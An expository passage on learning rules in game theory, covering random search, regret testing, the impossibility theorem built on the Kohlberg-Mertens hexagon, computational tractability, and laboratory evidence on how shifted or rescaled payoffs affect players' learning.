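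Another difficulty is how a player would come to have the right memory. Once the matrices are in place, the rule is uncoupled, because each player responds only to their own payoffs. But a theorist who chooses the matrices to suit a particular equilibrium needs to know the game, including everyone's payoffs. In the coordination example, the two players also have different memories, which work only as a pair. Fudenberg and Levine objected to this kind of prior coordination.

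Simple forecasts are less vulnerable to this objection, because a player can forecast the near future without knowing the game. But convergence in Jordan's game depends on λ, γ and the size of the payoffs, and players who cannot see one another's payoffs do not know which values would work. They might adjust their forecasts after seeing play cycle, but this adjustment would be another learning rule that also needs explaining.

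Memory can also be put in the players' environment instead of their rules. Jeng and Martins (2026), in *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, study payoffs that depend on how a large population's behavior compares with a smoothed record of its past. In their traffic example, this works like a toll that rises when congestion is growing. If the payoffs meet their conditions, the population converges to equilibrium under any rule with positive correlation and Nash stationarity, including the Smith dynamic. Drivers only have to compare the routes' current payoffs, while whoever sets the toll keeps track of past traffic.

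## Rules built to reach Nash equilibrium: random search and straight-line movement

The theorem showing that simple uncoupled rules cannot reach Nash equilibrium assumes that players move smoothly and without randomness. It doesn't apply to players who search at random, or to players who know the whole game and move in a straight line to an equilibrium. Theorists have proved that such rules reach equilibrium very generally, but few people call them natural.

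### Random search with two rounds of memory

Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, ask how much players must remember for random search to work. Each player sees everyone's actions but knows only their own payoffs. The search is difficult because each player can check only whether their own action is a best reply, so nobody can recognize an equilibrium alone.

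Remembering one round is not enough. In this game, where the row player's payoff comes first, the only pure equilibrium is C against C:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In every cell, at least one player has chosen a best reply. That player must not move, because the other player's payoffs might make this cell the only equilibrium, and a rule that always reaches equilibrium must not leave it. So at most one player moves in each round. One player may try C, but the other is then already choosing a best reply and does not follow.

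With two rounds of memory, the following rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability one in every game that has one:

1. If everyone's actions were the same in the last two rounds, and the player's own action is a best reply to the others', play it again.
2. Otherwise, choose among all actions with equal probability.

Once the players have played a pure equilibrium twice in a row, they repeat it forever. From any other position, they have some chance of reaching that point within three rounds, so they eventually do. The repetition signals everyone to test their own action.

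Random search can take a long time to reach an equilibrium. Ten players with two actions each have 1,024 combinations of actions. If only one is an equilibrium, the players must hit it by chance twice in a row, which takes about 1.05 million rounds on average. With 20 players, it takes about 1.1 trillion.

For games that may have only mixed equilibria, Hart and Mas-Colell let players look for a repeated block of many rounds and treat the frequencies in the block as mixed strategies. Longer but finite recall then brings the long-run frequencies of play close to an equilibrium. It cannot bring the strategies that players use in each round close to one. When players mix, a long run of one combination of actions eventually occurs by chance, and a player who remembers only that run cannot distinguish it from play in another game where that combination is the only equilibrium. Players can avoid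 this problem if they stop updating their memory once the search succeeds. Each player then keeps mixing with the frequencies they have found and ignores all later play.

### Regret testing, step by step

Players watch one another in the two-round rule, but in *Regret testing* (Foster and Young, 2006) a player sees only their own payoffs and need not know that there is an opponent. The player has a set of hats, each containing the same number of tickets with actions written on them, with one hat for every mixture that this number of tickets can represent. A "day" consists of many rounds.

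1. In each round, the player draws a ticket from the current hat, takes that action and puts the ticket back.
2. Now and then the telephone rings. While on the phone, the player absent-mindedly picks an action with equal probabilities instead of using the hat.
3. At the end of the day, the player works out the average payoff off the phone and the average payoff from each action on the phone.
4. If some action did better on the phone than the hat did, by more than a fixed tolerance, the player picks a new hat at random. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

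Suppose action A always pays 1 and B always pays 0. A player drawing from a hat with eight A's and two B's earns about 0.8 on average, while A earned 1 on the phone. If the tolerance is 0.1, the player throws the hat out, because the gap of 0.2 is too large. There are 11 possible hats, with zero to ten A's. If all are equally likely, the new hat has five A's on average, and the chance that it has fewer than eight is 8/11.

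So a player who was dissatisfied because they did not play A often enough will probably play it less often tomorrow. In this example the search soon ends anyway, since the player keeps any hat with ten A's. In a game, both players have to be satisfied at once. Foster and Young prove that in any finite two-player game, with suitable settings, play at every sufficiently late date is very probably close to a Nash equilibrium. The players find an equilibrium by chance and then stay there from inertia. A misleading day's sample can still make them leave, but on average this takes much longer than finding an equilibrium again. Germano and Lugosi modified the rule so that, in games with any finite number of players, the players' strategies converge to an equilibrium with probability one.

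With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the proof allows phone calls in at most 1.25% of rounds. Its bound for detecting that a player is well out of equilibrium then requires days of 32 million rounds. Shorter days may work in practice, but the number of hats also grows quickly with the number of tickets and actions. Ten tickets and ten actions give each player 92,378 possible hats, so two players have about 8.5 billion pairs to search.

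### What is wrong with it as psychology

Foster and Young write that regret testing should not be read literally as an empirical model, "any more than fictitious play should be". But they defend its parts, arguing that people stick with what works and start looking around when they think they could do better. The rule is also not hard to carry out, since a player with ten actions has to store only about two dozen numbers.

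The rule's weakness is that the player learns from the phone calls which action did best, then ignores this when choosing a new hat. Foster and Young concede that choosing all hats with equal probability "lacks behavioral plausibility", and suggest that the player might usually switch to the best action and pick a random hat only by mistake. Their theorem still holds, because it only requires every hat to have some minimum chance of being chosen. But the players then rely on mistakes to find mixed equilibria, so the search takes longer the more sensibly they behave. With 11 hats each, two players who are both choosing new hats draw a particular pair of mixed ones with probability 1 in 121. If each chooses at random only 1% of the time, the probability falls to about 1 in 1.2 million.

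Hypothesis testing, an earlier rule from Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, has the same flaw. Young (2016) gives a short version in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*. The player has a hypothesis about the opponent's mixed strategy and plays a smoothed best reply to it. From time to time, the player records the opponent's actions for a while and compares their frequencies with the hypothesis. If they differ by too much, the player adopts a new hypothesis at random. A scientist would also test a hypothesis against data, but here the new hypothesis need not fit the data that ruled out the old one. A player who expected A half the time and has just counted it in 90% of rounds may next assume that the opponent plays A 20% of the time.

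The search in these rules can be made less blind only to a limited extent. Hart and Mas-Colell consider a very mild condition, that a player never plays the action that is currently worst. In Jordan's game, three players try to differ from one another, and each has only two actions. Avoiding the worst action therefore means playing the best reply, and best replies never settle at the mixed equilibrium. The guarantee of reaching Nash equilibrium thus requires players to make bad moves sometimes, which is why Hart and Mas-Colell distinguish "exhaustive search" from the natural, adaptive rules that lead to correlated equilibrium.

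A random search rule can be invariant. The two-round rule depends only on which actions are best replies, so neither bonuses nor a change in one player's unit of payoff affects it. This makes it more invariant than the replicator dynamic, but it fails no-regret. If the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma alternates between cooperating and defecting, without trying to exploit the player, the last two rounds are never the same. The player therefore randomizes forever and cooperates half the time. Defecting would earn 1.5 more on average than cooperating, so their regret is 0.75 per round.

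A regret tester can also fail badly, though it takes a shrewder opponent. Suppose the player has 11 hats and earns 1 for matching the opponent, who can recognize the current hat. The opponent plays B on days when the hat has nine or ten A's, and A on all other days. With a tolerance of 0.1, the player changes hats every day and earns about 0.34 per round, while always playing A would have earned 0.82.

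But regret matching also has regret against a hostile opponent, and Hart and Mas-Colell still call it natural. The two rules differ in interpretability, because a regret tester's payoffs explain when the player changes strategy but not the direction of the change.

### The impossibility theorem and its hexagon

Instead of searching randomly, a rule could give up uncoupledness and let each player's movement depend on everyone's payoffs. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, prove that even this is not enough to reach Nash equilibrium in every game. Their theorem covers all deterministic dynamics, in continuous or discrete time, in which future strategies depend continuously on current ones. Its only assumption linking the dynamics to the game is that players at a Nash equilibrium stay there.

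The proof uses a game that Kohlberg and Mertens published in 1986:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Center | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six of the nine cells are equilibria. Starting from Top and Left, the column player can shift gradually to Right without losing anything, and every mixture on the way is an equilibrium. The row player can then shift from Top to Center, the column player from Right to Middle, the row player to Bottom, the column player to Left, and the row player back to Top. These mixtures form a six-sided loop, and the game has no other equilibria.

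Milionis and colleagues define convergence with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall continually along every path until the players reach an equilibrium and must be the same at all equilibria that are connected to one another. In this game, the function would have to take its lowest value everywhere on the loop, and every path would have to lead there.

If a dynamic did this, then after enough time it would have moved every strategy profile into a thin tube around the loop, without tearing the space or moving the loop. But the space of strategy profiles has no holes, so one can shrink the loop to a point within it. Running the dynamic on each stage of the shrinking would then shrink the loop to a point inside the tube, which is impossible because the tube has a hole in the middle. For the same reason, one can't press a rubber disk onto its own rim without tearing it if the rim stays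 fixed.

The theorem depends on a strong definition of convergence. Gil Kalai and Venkat Anantharam independently suggested a dynamic that seems to refute the result. In it, a disk spans the loop, all other profiles move towards the disk, and points inside the disk drift from bottom to top, slowing down as they approach the rim. Every path then ends at an equilibrium. The dynamic does not count as convergent because a profile just inside the bottom of the rim travels all the way to the top, and no height function that is level along the whole rim can fall along such paths. Tiny disturbances could also keep the players going round forever by nudging them along the rim and off it again at the bottom. The theorem therefore shows that players cannot reach equilibrium robustly in this game, but not that they must fail to reach it.

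The requirement that all equilibria be rest points also matters. Without it, players could move in a straight line to a chosen equilibrium, passing through others if necessary, and their distance from it would be a valid height.

Unlike almost all games, this one is degenerate, meaning that it depends on exact ties between payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, a 2022 preprint by Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, offers a partial answer. It shows that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, there is a range of games near this one in which no dynamic converges to the approximate equilibria, where players could gain up to about 0.09 by deviating. But the result assumes that players stay put at every approximate equilibrium, which is a strong assumption when they could still gain by moving.

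### Walking to a chosen equilibrium

Nondegenerate games don't have this obstacle, because they have an odd number of equilibria, all separate. Milionis and colleagues choose one equilibrium and move the players straight towards it, at a speed proportional to the total the players could gain by switching to best replies. The speed is zero at every equilibrium, as required, and the distance to the target falls everywhere else.

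Consider two players who each earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, with both playing A as the target. If they start by playing A with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3, they move to the target even though B initially gives each of them a much higher expected payoff than A. If both start at 0.2, the line to the target passes through the mixed equilibrium, where each plays A with probability ½, so they slow down as they approach it and never get past.

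A player who follows this rule moves toward lower payoffs whenever the target is in that direction. If the other player sticks to B, the first player still moves to A and earns 0 from then on. The rule also requires the players to know the whole game and agree on a target, and Fudenberg and Levine objected to this kind of prior coordination. Bonuses do not affect the rule, since they change neither the equilibria nor the gains from switching.

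Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, object to straight-line movement on different grounds. They call a dynamic *locally tractable* if a computer can find the next step from any point in polynomial time. Straight-line movement is not known to meet this condition, because the players have to find an equilibrium before they can step towards it, and no known method does this in polynomial time in all games.

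PPAD is the class of search problems that always have a solution and that one can quickly translate into the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. If P = PPAD, there would be a fast method for finding an equilibrium of any two-player game, which most researchers consider unlikely. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a locally tractable dynamic that converges to Nash equilibrium in every game would imply P = PPAD.

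The conjecture does not follow from the difficulty of finding equilibria. Each step could be easy and the journey exponentially long, and Milionis and colleagues note that there are systems with easy steps that converge to points far harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues have proved results for three cases:

| Dynamic | If it were locally tractable |
|---|---|
| Players walk straight to one equilibrium | P = PPAD |
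| Players walk to different equilibria in different regions, with smooth transitions | NP = RP |
| Any convergent dynamic with a Lyapunov function that is also easy to compute | PPAD = CLS |

One step of the straight-line rule is enough to identify the line on which its target lies. In a two-player game, the conditions for equilibrium along a line are quadratic inequalities in one variable, so a computer can solve them quickly to find the target.

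In the second case, one step from a random point shows whether the game has more than one equilibrium. The step points directly at the equilibrium if there is only one, but if there are several, the smooth transitions almost always make the step point slightly to one side of all of them. Deciding whether a game has a second equilibrium is NP-hard, so a fast randomized method for it would imply NP = RP, where RP is the class of problems that such methods can solve with a small chance of error in one direction.

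The third result covers many more rules. If an easily computed height fell at every step toward equilibrium, finding equilibrium would be a local search problem, and so would every other problem in PPAD. PPAD would then equal CLS, the class of problems that are in both PPAD and local search, but researchers generally believe that CLS is smaller.

The remaining rules have a height function that, if one could write it down, would be hard to compute. Biggar and colleagues show why the same style of proof fails for these rules with a game between Bob, who wants to find an equilibrium, and Alice, who claims to have a convergent dynamic. Bob may ask for the dynamic's next step at polynomially many points. Alice answers with tiny steps of the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, which Bob could have calculated himself. She then reveals a dynamic that matches her answers in tiny balls around Bob's points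 and moves in a straight line to an equilibrium everywhere else. If P ≠ PPAD, there are games in which Bob has learned nothing useful and Alice's dynamic does converge. A proof of the conjecture will therefore have to analyze the dynamic itself instead of only querying it.

### Most large games are easier

An impossibility theorem needs only one game in which a learning rule fails to reach Nash equilibrium. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) examines how common such games are for the best-response dynamic with inertia, a rule with one round of memory. In each round, every player independently switches to a best reply to the last round's actions with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats their own action.

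In a graph of a game's action combinations, an arrow runs from one combination to another whenever one player would make that move by switching to a best reply. A game is "connected" if it has a pure equilibrium and every pure equilibrium can be reached by following arrows from any combination that is not itself a pure equilibrium. In a connected game, players with inertia reach a pure equilibrium with probability one, because there is always some chance that they move one at a time along a path to it.

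The main theorem covers games without ties that have a pure equilibrium. The share of these games that are not connected shrinks exponentially with the number of players, as long as no player has too many actions. Nearly all of these games still contain cycles, but the players can get out of them.

The reason is that traps are rare. In the counterexamples to one-round rules, play is trapped in a cycle of action combinations. At each combination, exactly one player wants to switch actions, and that player has only one best reply. If ten players have two actions each and the payoffs are random, the chance that exactly one player wants to switch at a given combination is 10/1,024, or about 1%. With 20 players it is about 0.002%, and a trap requires a whole cycle of such combinations.

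*Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies how connectivity changes when the number of actions grows instead. With three players, the share of games that are not connected approaches 1.3%, and with four it approaches about 0.002%. By contrast, almost no two-player games with many actions are connected. Even so, an earlier result shows that in nearly all such games that have a pure equilibrium, players who accept any better reply, rather than only the best one, can reach a pure equilibrium from every starting point.

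These results make Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem seem less of an obstacle to reaching pure equilibria. They don't apply to the large random games that have no pure equilibrium, about 37% of the total. They also don't establish how long convergence takes, as Johnston and colleagues point out, and the path may have to cross a graph whose size grows exponentially with the number of players. A random game may also be a poor model of a market or a road network, where payoffs are highly structured.

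Still, the inertia rule is much easier to accept as behavior than choosing a hat at random. Its weakness is that it can leave a player with regret. For example, a player who earns 1 for matching the opponent might switch with probability ½ after each mismatch. If the opponent alternates between A and B, this player matches only a third of the time, while always playing A would match half the time.

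### Is tractability a fourth criterion?

| Rule | Unaffected by bonuses | No-regret | Payoffs explain the direction of change | One step is easy to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-round random search | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Regret testing | On average | No | No | Yes |
| Straight line to an equilibrium | Yes | No | No | Not in all games, unless P = PPAD |
| Best replies with inertia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

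Biggar and colleagues conclude that the known convergent dynamics are "unsuitable as models of player behavior" because they are not locally tractable. Tractability is distinct from interpretability, although one could treat it as part of interpretability on the grounds that an instruction nobody can carry out does not describe behavior. A computer can easily take each step of regret testing, but picking a random hat is still not a recognizable human reaction. The instruction "head for the equilibrium" is easy to understand, but following it may be impossible in a large game.

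Tractability is therefore better treated as a separate, minimal condition, since a player must be able to follow a rule before it matters whether anyone would. It also rules out nothing in small games. The equilibria of a coordination game with two actions are easy to find by hand, but that doesn't make it any more natural to move straight to one of them against one's own payoffs. In such a game, the straight-line rule is ruled out because it isn't interpretable and uses the other players' payoffs.

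The condition should apply to single steps, not to the time a rule takes to reach equilibrium. People may well follow a rule that would need a trillion rounds to converge, or one that never converges. Slow convergence is therefore no evidence that people don't follow the rule, but it does undermine the claim that they will eventually reach equilibrium.

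## Laboratory players when payoffs are shifted or rescaled

Invariance under strategic equivalence is the easiest of the three criteria to test on people. An experimenter can give two groups games with the same incentives but different payoffs and compare what they do. How the payoffs differ matters, because people, like learning rules, can respond to one kind of change and ignore another. Adding 10 to every payoff only moves the zero of the scale. Adding 10 to a player's payoff whenever the other player defects also leaves every gain from switching actions unchanged, but it changes which outcomes are good and gives each player power over the other's income. Multiplying all payoffs by 10 makes every gain from switching ten times as large.

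### Reinforcement and the zero of the scale

Many models that economists fit to laboratory data start from reinforcement, the idea that actions become more likely when they have yielded high payoffs. Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Games*, gave this idea a simple form. Each action has a positive number called its propensity, and the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its propensity. In the basic version of such a model, the player adds each payoff to the propensity of the action that produced it and leaves the other propensities unchanged.

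Suppose action A always pays 2, B always pays 1, and both propensities start at 10. Choosing A raises its propensity to 12 and its probability from ½ to 12/22 (about 0.55). Choosing B lowers the probability of A to 10/21 (about 0.48). If both payoffs are 10 higher, choosing A raises its probability to 22/32 (about 0.69), and choosing B lowers it to 10/31 (about 0.32). The player's first choices, which are random, then have a much larger effect on later ones.

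On average, the player also learns more slowly. A's payoff is still 1 higher than B's, but this difference affects the choice probabilities less as the propensities grow, and the propensities now grow by 11 or 12 per round instead of 1 or 2. If we ignore chance and follow the average change, the player reaches a 90% probability of choosing A after 480 rounds in the original task, and after about 260 billion rounds with the extra 10. In both tasks the player eventually chooses A almost always, so a theorem about the long run would not show this difference in speed.

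Subtracting the lowest possible payoff from every payoff removes this effect. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, count the 1995 version of the model among those that predict no effect of an added constant. But the subtraction doesn't remove the effect of a bonus that depends on the other player's action. In the prisoner's dilemma with a bonus of 10 when the other player defects, the lowest payoff is 3, so cooperating against a defector counts as 7 instead of 0. If a player's propensities for both actions were 10 before that round, the player cooperates in the next round with probability 17/27, or about 0.63, instead of ½.

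Rescaling payoffs matters less for this rule, because doubling all payoffs has the same effect as halving the initial propensities, whose influence fades as the player gains experience.

### Payoffs the player did not get

In Camerer and Ho's experience-weighted attraction model, players also learn from forgone payoffs, which are what the other actions would have earned. Each action has a score called an attraction. In a simplified version, the player multiplies every attraction by a number φ, which makes old experience fade, then adds the latest payoff in full for the chosen action and a fraction δ of the forgone payoff for each other action. The probability of each action is proportional to e raised to λ times its attraction, where λ measures how sensitive the player is to differences in attraction. The full model also tracks the player's amount of experience, so that attractions can behave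 like averages instead of totals.

If δ is 0, the player learns only from payoffs received, as in reinforcement. If δ is 1, payoffs received and forgone count equally, and with φ = 1 the simplified rule is exponential weights. Suppose again that A pays 2 and B pays 1, the attractions start out equal, λ is 0.2, and the player has just chosen A. The probability of choosing A again is then:

| Weight δ on forgone payoffs | Original payoffs | 10 added to both payoffs |
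|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The numbers would be the same if the extra 10 were a bonus for something the other player did in that round. Within this model, whether players meet the invariance criterion therefore depends on one number, δ, which researchers can estimate. If δ is below 1, a bonus makes players more likely to repeat whatever they did when they received it, and a larger bonus has a larger effect.

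### The same amount added to every payoff

Erev and colleagues built on an earlier experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Erev in which people guessed 500 times which of two events would happen. One event had a probability of 0.7, so the best strategy was to guess it every time. In one condition, a right guess earned 4 points and a wrong guess earned nothing. The other two conditions subtracted the same amount from both payoffs, making them 2 and −2 points in one and 0 and −4 in the other. People chose the more likely event significantly less often in the condition without losses than in the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

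To see whether the same thing happens in games, Erev and colleagues had 56 students play in pairs for 500 rounds. Each player had two actions, and the pair's choices determined each player's chance of winning the round. The players did not know these chances. For half of the pairs, a win paid 1 point and a loss 0. For the other half, a win paid 0.5 and a loss −0.5, and each player started with 250 more points to make up the difference.

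Players in the version with losses chose the action with the better record so far in 67.9% of rounds, compared with 63.2% in the other version. Erev and colleagues call the difference small but significant, but with a t statistic of 2.0 on 26 degrees of freedom, it reaches the 5% level only in a one-sided test. An earlier study by Rapoport and Boebel found no significant effect of adding a constant to the payoffs in a game with five actions per player, although the study lasted only 120 rounds.

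The most informative result came from a larger shift, in which another 28 students did the guessing task for either 6 and 2 points or −2 and −6. Although the two conditions differ by 8 points per guess, the students learned at about the same speed in both, and about as slowly as in the original condition with 4 and 0. Two further experiments, with 18 students each, mixed in 50 rounds that paid 0 regardless of the guess, and again found no difference. An experiment with nine people per condition could easily miss a moderate effect, but the basic reinforcement rule predicts a large effect from a shift of 8 points, as does Camerer and Ho's model with δ well below 1. The data therefore contradict both strict invariance and the simplest rules that violate it.

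Coordination games provide a different test, because a shift can change which equilibrium the players reach. In a stag hunt, two players each choose stag or hare. Suppose stag pays 5 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always pays 3. If we subtract 1 from every payoff, hare always pays 2 and stag pays 4 or −1, so a player who wants to avoid a possible loss would choose hare. If we subtract 4 instead, hare always loses 1 and stag pays 1 or −4, so a player who wants to avoid a certain loss would choose stag.

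Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2012), in *Payoff Levels, Loss Avoidance, and Equilibrium Selection in Games with Multiple Equilibria*, tested both kinds of loss avoidance. According to the working paper, *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt*, people played three stag hunts whose payoffs differed only by a constant. Their behavior differed across the games, and all the significant differences were in the direction loss avoidance predicts. These differences were hard to detect in the first round but grew as play went on.

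This growth could mean that people learn differently when payoffs include losses, or it could come from a small initial difference in preferences. If a few more people choose hare at the start, their partners earn less from stag and switch to hare too, even if everyone uses the same learning rule in all three games.

### Amounts that depend on the other player

The experiments described so far added the same constant to every outcome. Strategic equivalence requires much more, because players must also ignore amounts that depend on what others do. Jessie and Kendall tested this with two-action games that had the same strategic part but different non-strategic parts, and Kendall did the same with stag hunts in a separate study. *Do Nonstrategic Considerations Matter for Behavior in Games?* (Garcia-Galocha, Iñarra and Iriberri, 2022) reports that behavior changed significantly in both studies,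 and that in the stag hunts it changed both in one-off games and over 75 rounds of repeated play.

Garcia-Galocha and colleagues point out that, in both designs, the outcome that the non-strategic part favored always had the highest total payoff. The players might have wanted that total, or they might have chosen the action that gave the other player more on average. To separate these explanations, Garcia-Galocha and colleagues had 200 students at the University of the Basque Country play eleven games with three actions each, once as the row player and once as the column player. The students learned the results only after making all 22 choices.

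One group of three games shared the same gains from switching. In the baseline game, all payoffs were between 5.56 and 7.62. In one altered version, the row player's third action raised the column player's payoff by 5 and the second action lowered it by 5. The share of row players who chose the third action rose from 23% to 69.5%.

Caution explains this result better than kindness does. The row player's own payoffs had also changed, by amounts that depended on the column player's action. The row player's lowest possible payoff was now 2.56 from the third action, compared with 0.56 from the first and 1.56 from the second. In another altered version, the third action helped the column player just as much, but the second action had the highest worst-case payoff for the row player. In that version, only 28% of row players chose the third action and 42% chose the second. In both altered games,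 players in both roles most often chose the action with the highest worst-case payoff, as cautious players would.

Caution explains only part of how players responded. In another group of equivalent games, the baseline had an equilibrium that gave the row player 9.15 and the column player 6.32, the highest combined payoff in the game. Changing only the non-strategic part reduced these payoffs to 5.15 and 2.32, while another outcome now gave the players 11.71 and 10.02. The share choosing the equilibrium action fell from 90% to 55.5% among row players and from 56.5% to 38% among column players. For row players, the equilibrium action guaranteed the highest minimum payoff in both games, yet most of those who abandoned it chose the action that could lead to the better joint outcome.

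The effects may be more widespread than the paper's tests suggest. Its main test numbers the actions 1, 2 and 3 and compares the average choice, so it can miss a change when some players switch from action 2 to 1 and others to 3. In one comparison, the share of column players choosing action 2 fell from 92% to 77%, but the average hardly changed and the test found no significant difference.

Newer data could provide many more comparisons of this kind. In *Understanding Human Behavior via Similarity* (Camilo Moore, Germano and Nagel, 2026), each participant played all 78 two-action games in which a player's four possible payoffs are 1, 2, 3 and 4. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating yields 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 if they defect, while defecting yields 4 or 2. Subtracting 2 from each player's payoff when the other cooperates, and adding 2 when the other defects,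 gives another of the 78 games, in which mutual defection is best for both players. Each participant therefore played both games, although only once each.

### A change of unit

Under many noisy choice rules, people should choose the better action more often when the stakes are higher. Suppose the ratio of two actions' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their payoffs. If one action pays 1 more, the player chooses it 73% of the time. If all payoffs are four times as large, the difference is 4 and the player chooses it 98% of the time. In a logit equilibrium of a game, each player responds in this noisy way to the others' actual behavior, which is equally noisy.

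*The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey, 1999) tested this prediction in asymmetric games with two actions per player and a single mixed equilibrium. The data gave little support to the predicted effects of payoff size. A version of the theory that allowed people to differ fitted significantly better. People may still respond to scale in some way that the logit equilibrium does not predict. But Erev and colleagues conclude, partly from earlier work on guessing tasks, that people are relatively insensitive to multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant.

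If people don't learn twice as fast when all payoffs double, they differ from the replicator dynamic, which does. They may judge payoffs relative to how much payoffs usually vary. In a rule used by Erev and colleagues, the player keeps an average payoff for each action and divides it by a measure of how variable payoffs have been. Doubling every payoff doubles both numbers, so their ratio stays the same. Adding a constant to every payoff also has no effect, because it raises all the averages equally and doesn't change the variability. A bonus that depends only on the other player's action leaves the game strategically equivalent, but it usually makes payoffs more variable, so the player responds less to a given difference between actions.

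### Is money the payoff?

Experimenters control how much money players receive, but the payoffs in game theory are utilities, numbers that represent everything a player cares about. A defender of invariance can therefore argue that none of these experiments tests it. If people dislike losses or care about what others earn, shifting the money changes how much utility a player gains by switching actions. The original and shifted games are then not equivalent, and a learning rule that responds only to those gains should produce different behavior in each.

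Most people are cautious about risk, which is a good reason to expect this. For example, say the other player is equally likely to choose Left or Right. Action A pays 5 in both cases, while B pays 10 against Left and 0 against Right. If we subtract 5 from both actions' payoffs against Left and add 5 to both against Right, B always pays 5 and A becomes the gamble between 0 and 10. A player who obeys strategic equivalence in money must make the same choice in both games, so someone who chooses A in the first game because it is safe must choose the gamble in the second. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) uses an argument of this kind to show that invariance in money makes players effectively risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average earnings.

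Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, show that the defence can yield precise predictions. They kept the logit equilibrium but replaced each money payoff x with x^(1 − r), where a larger r means more caution. They estimated r separately for three sets of experiments and got 0.42, 0.44 and 0.43. The last estimate is from McKelvey and colleagues' data, which include 4,800 choices. With r = 0.43, a payoff of 90 counts about 3.5 times as much as a payoff of 10, rather than 9 times.

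In a new game, each player chose between a safe action that paid 200 or 160 and a risky one that paid 370 or 10. If players were risk-neutral, the column player would choose the risky action at least half the time, however noisy their choices were. In six groups of 10 to 12 people, column players chose it only 35% of the time. The same people's choices between lotteries gave an estimate of r = 0.31, which predicted the average behavior in the game quite accurately. Goeree and colleagues found the same caution in an older experiment that had paid people in lottery tickets to make them risk-neutral, so this common remedy does not seem to work.

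The defence is therefore more than an excuse, because one number, measured outside the game, can predict choices inside it. But it has trouble with the guessing experiments. A guess there has only two possible payoffs, so the average advantage of the better guess is always 0.4 times the difference in utility between being right and being wrong. Caution or loss aversion can only make this difference larger or smaller. The defence must therefore assume that people learn faster when the difference is larger, although the evidence suggests that they are not very sensitive to scale. Here are the differences if a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size:

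| Points for a right and a wrong guess | Difference in utility | Observed learning | Is only a wrong guess a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4 | Slower | No |
| 6 and 2 | 4 | Slower | No |
| 2 and −2 | 6 | Faster | Yes |
| 0 and −4 | 8 | Faster | Yes |
| −2 and −6 | 8 | Slower | No |

Loss aversion predicts fast learning in the last condition, but learning there was slow. The final column fits all five conditions. Erev and colleagues suggest that people sometimes choose whichever option has lost less often, which would explain this pattern. The comparison gives no guidance when both options always lose or neither ever does. This explanation changes the learning rule rather than what people value. Of the models they compared, the one with this rule fitted the guessing data best and had the fewest parameters. However, a model in which people compare payoffs with a reference point that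 adjusts to experience better predicted behavior in 12 earlier games. Both models were proposed after the data were collected, and five conditions are too few to settle the matter.

A defender could reply that people in the last condition came to expect a loss and so stopped experiencing a payoff of −2 as a loss. But if experience changes what people count as a loss, that change is itself part of how they learn, and it becomes hard to separate their preferences from their learning rule.

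The experiments with 22 choices and no feedback support the defence more strongly. The players could not learn from results, so their response to the shifted payoffs must come from what they valued or how they reasoned about the game. These experiments are not evidence against an invariant learning rule, but they do show that a theory that uses only the strategic part of the money payoffs would mispredict where learning starts.

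Better data could distinguish the two accounts. An experimenter could measure each person's caution and concern for others, then design pairs of games that are equivalent in the estimated utilities instead of in money. If people still learned differently in the two games, the difference would be hard to attribute to preferences. A computer opponent with a fixed schedule would also help, because it removes concern for the other player's income and prevents a small initial difference from growing through the opponent's reactions, as it can in a stag hunt. A difference in preferences should then affect choices from the start, while a difference in learning should appear only as people gain experience.

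If concern for others is the explanation, it is also harder to call the players' rule uncoupled. A rule that responds to the other player's income is uncoupled only if we count that income as part of the player's own payoff. Even then, the player must know how their actions affect what the other person earns, which is the kind of information that uncoupled rules were supposed to do without.

### What a few hundred rounds can show

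Most of these experiments measure how quickly people learn at first, not where they end up. In guessing tasks where one event has a 70% probability, people typically choose it about 70% of the time after 100 to 200 rounds, then move slowly towards always choosing it. A difference between groups after 500 rounds could be permanent, or one group could be approaching the same behaviour faster.

The incentive to keep learning is also small. In the condition with 4 and 0 points, always guessing the likelier event earns 2.8 points per round on average, and matching its probability earns 2.32. Over 500 rounds, matching earns 240 fewer points, worth about 70 cents. People who stop improving once they match probabilities may have judged that more effort isn't worth it, and they might behave differently in a market where the same mistake costs them money for years.

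In *Dynamic Structure in Four-strategy Game* (2022), groups of six people played 1,000 rounds against randomly chosen partners, which took two and a half to three hours. That is enough to observe cycles in play, but many theorems about learning describe what happens after far more rounds. Laboratory sessions cannot be much longer, and tired players may change their behavior for reasons unrelated to payoffs.

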